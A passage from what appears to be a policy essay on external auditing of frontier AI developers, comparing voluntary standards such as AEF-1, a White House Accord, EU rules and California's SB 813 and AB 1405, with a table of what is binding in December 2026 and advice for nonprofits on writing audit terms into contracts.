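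The people who write voluntary rules also tend to know more than governments do. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues for private auditors partly because governments may lack the technical expertise, capacity and agility to do the work alone. That seems right about expertise, but a government can draw on outside experts without handing over the decision. SB 813 does this by requiring working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Companies will try to weaken the criteria there, as industry groups have already tried to do; the Business Software Alliance (2026) formally opposed the bill two weeks before it became law. But in a working group, they at least have to argue for weaker rules in front of people who disagree.

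Writing a rule quickly is also less of an advantage if the rule lacks important details. A promise to hire "an external auditor" took one page because it left out who chooses the auditor, what the auditor sees and who reads the report, which take lawmakers years to settle.

The two approaches can influence each other. SB 813 requires the state agency to consider existing standards, including those from auditors and developers, when drawing up its criteria. AEF-1 is an obvious candidate. If the AI Evaluator Forum fixes its gaps on recent jobs and competitors' money before 2028, California may copy the improved version. Otherwise, the gaps could become law. Developers can submit their own standards too, so nonprofits that want strict terms have a good reason to take part. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she expects the laws to lead to "more required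 or expected audits". OpenAI said it would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments, but called the California laws a step in the right direction.

### What is binding in December 2026

| Rule | Status | What a developer must do about outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Voluntary standard for evaluators | Nothing |
| Open letter, assurance levels, clearinghouse | Proposals | Nothing |
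| White House Accord | Signed, but not legally enforceable | Hire an auditor by 31 December, by its own promise |
| EU AI Act | Law, with fines | Evaluate the most capable models, though not necessarily with outsiders |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary to sign | Signatories use outside evaluators, with two exceptions |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Law | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
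| California SB 813 | Law from 1 January 2027 | Nothing |
| California AB 1405 | Law, with registration from 2029 | Nothing, as its duties fall on auditors |

So no rule in the table legally requires an American developer to admit any evaluator. The contract with the developer is still the only document that gives a nonprofit rights it could enforce in court.

That makes it worth copying the voluntary rules into the contract. It could state that the work follows a named version of AEF-1, with extra questions about recent jobs and competitors' stakes, and that the developer accepts the open letter's limits on redaction. If the developer has signed the Accord, the contract could also name the nonprofit as its external auditor and guarantee it a meeting with the board committee without managers present. A company that has publicly promised these things will find it awkward to keep them out of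 the contract. These terms last only as long as the contract, so the nonprofit should try to negotiate renewal before it delivers its first unwelcome report.
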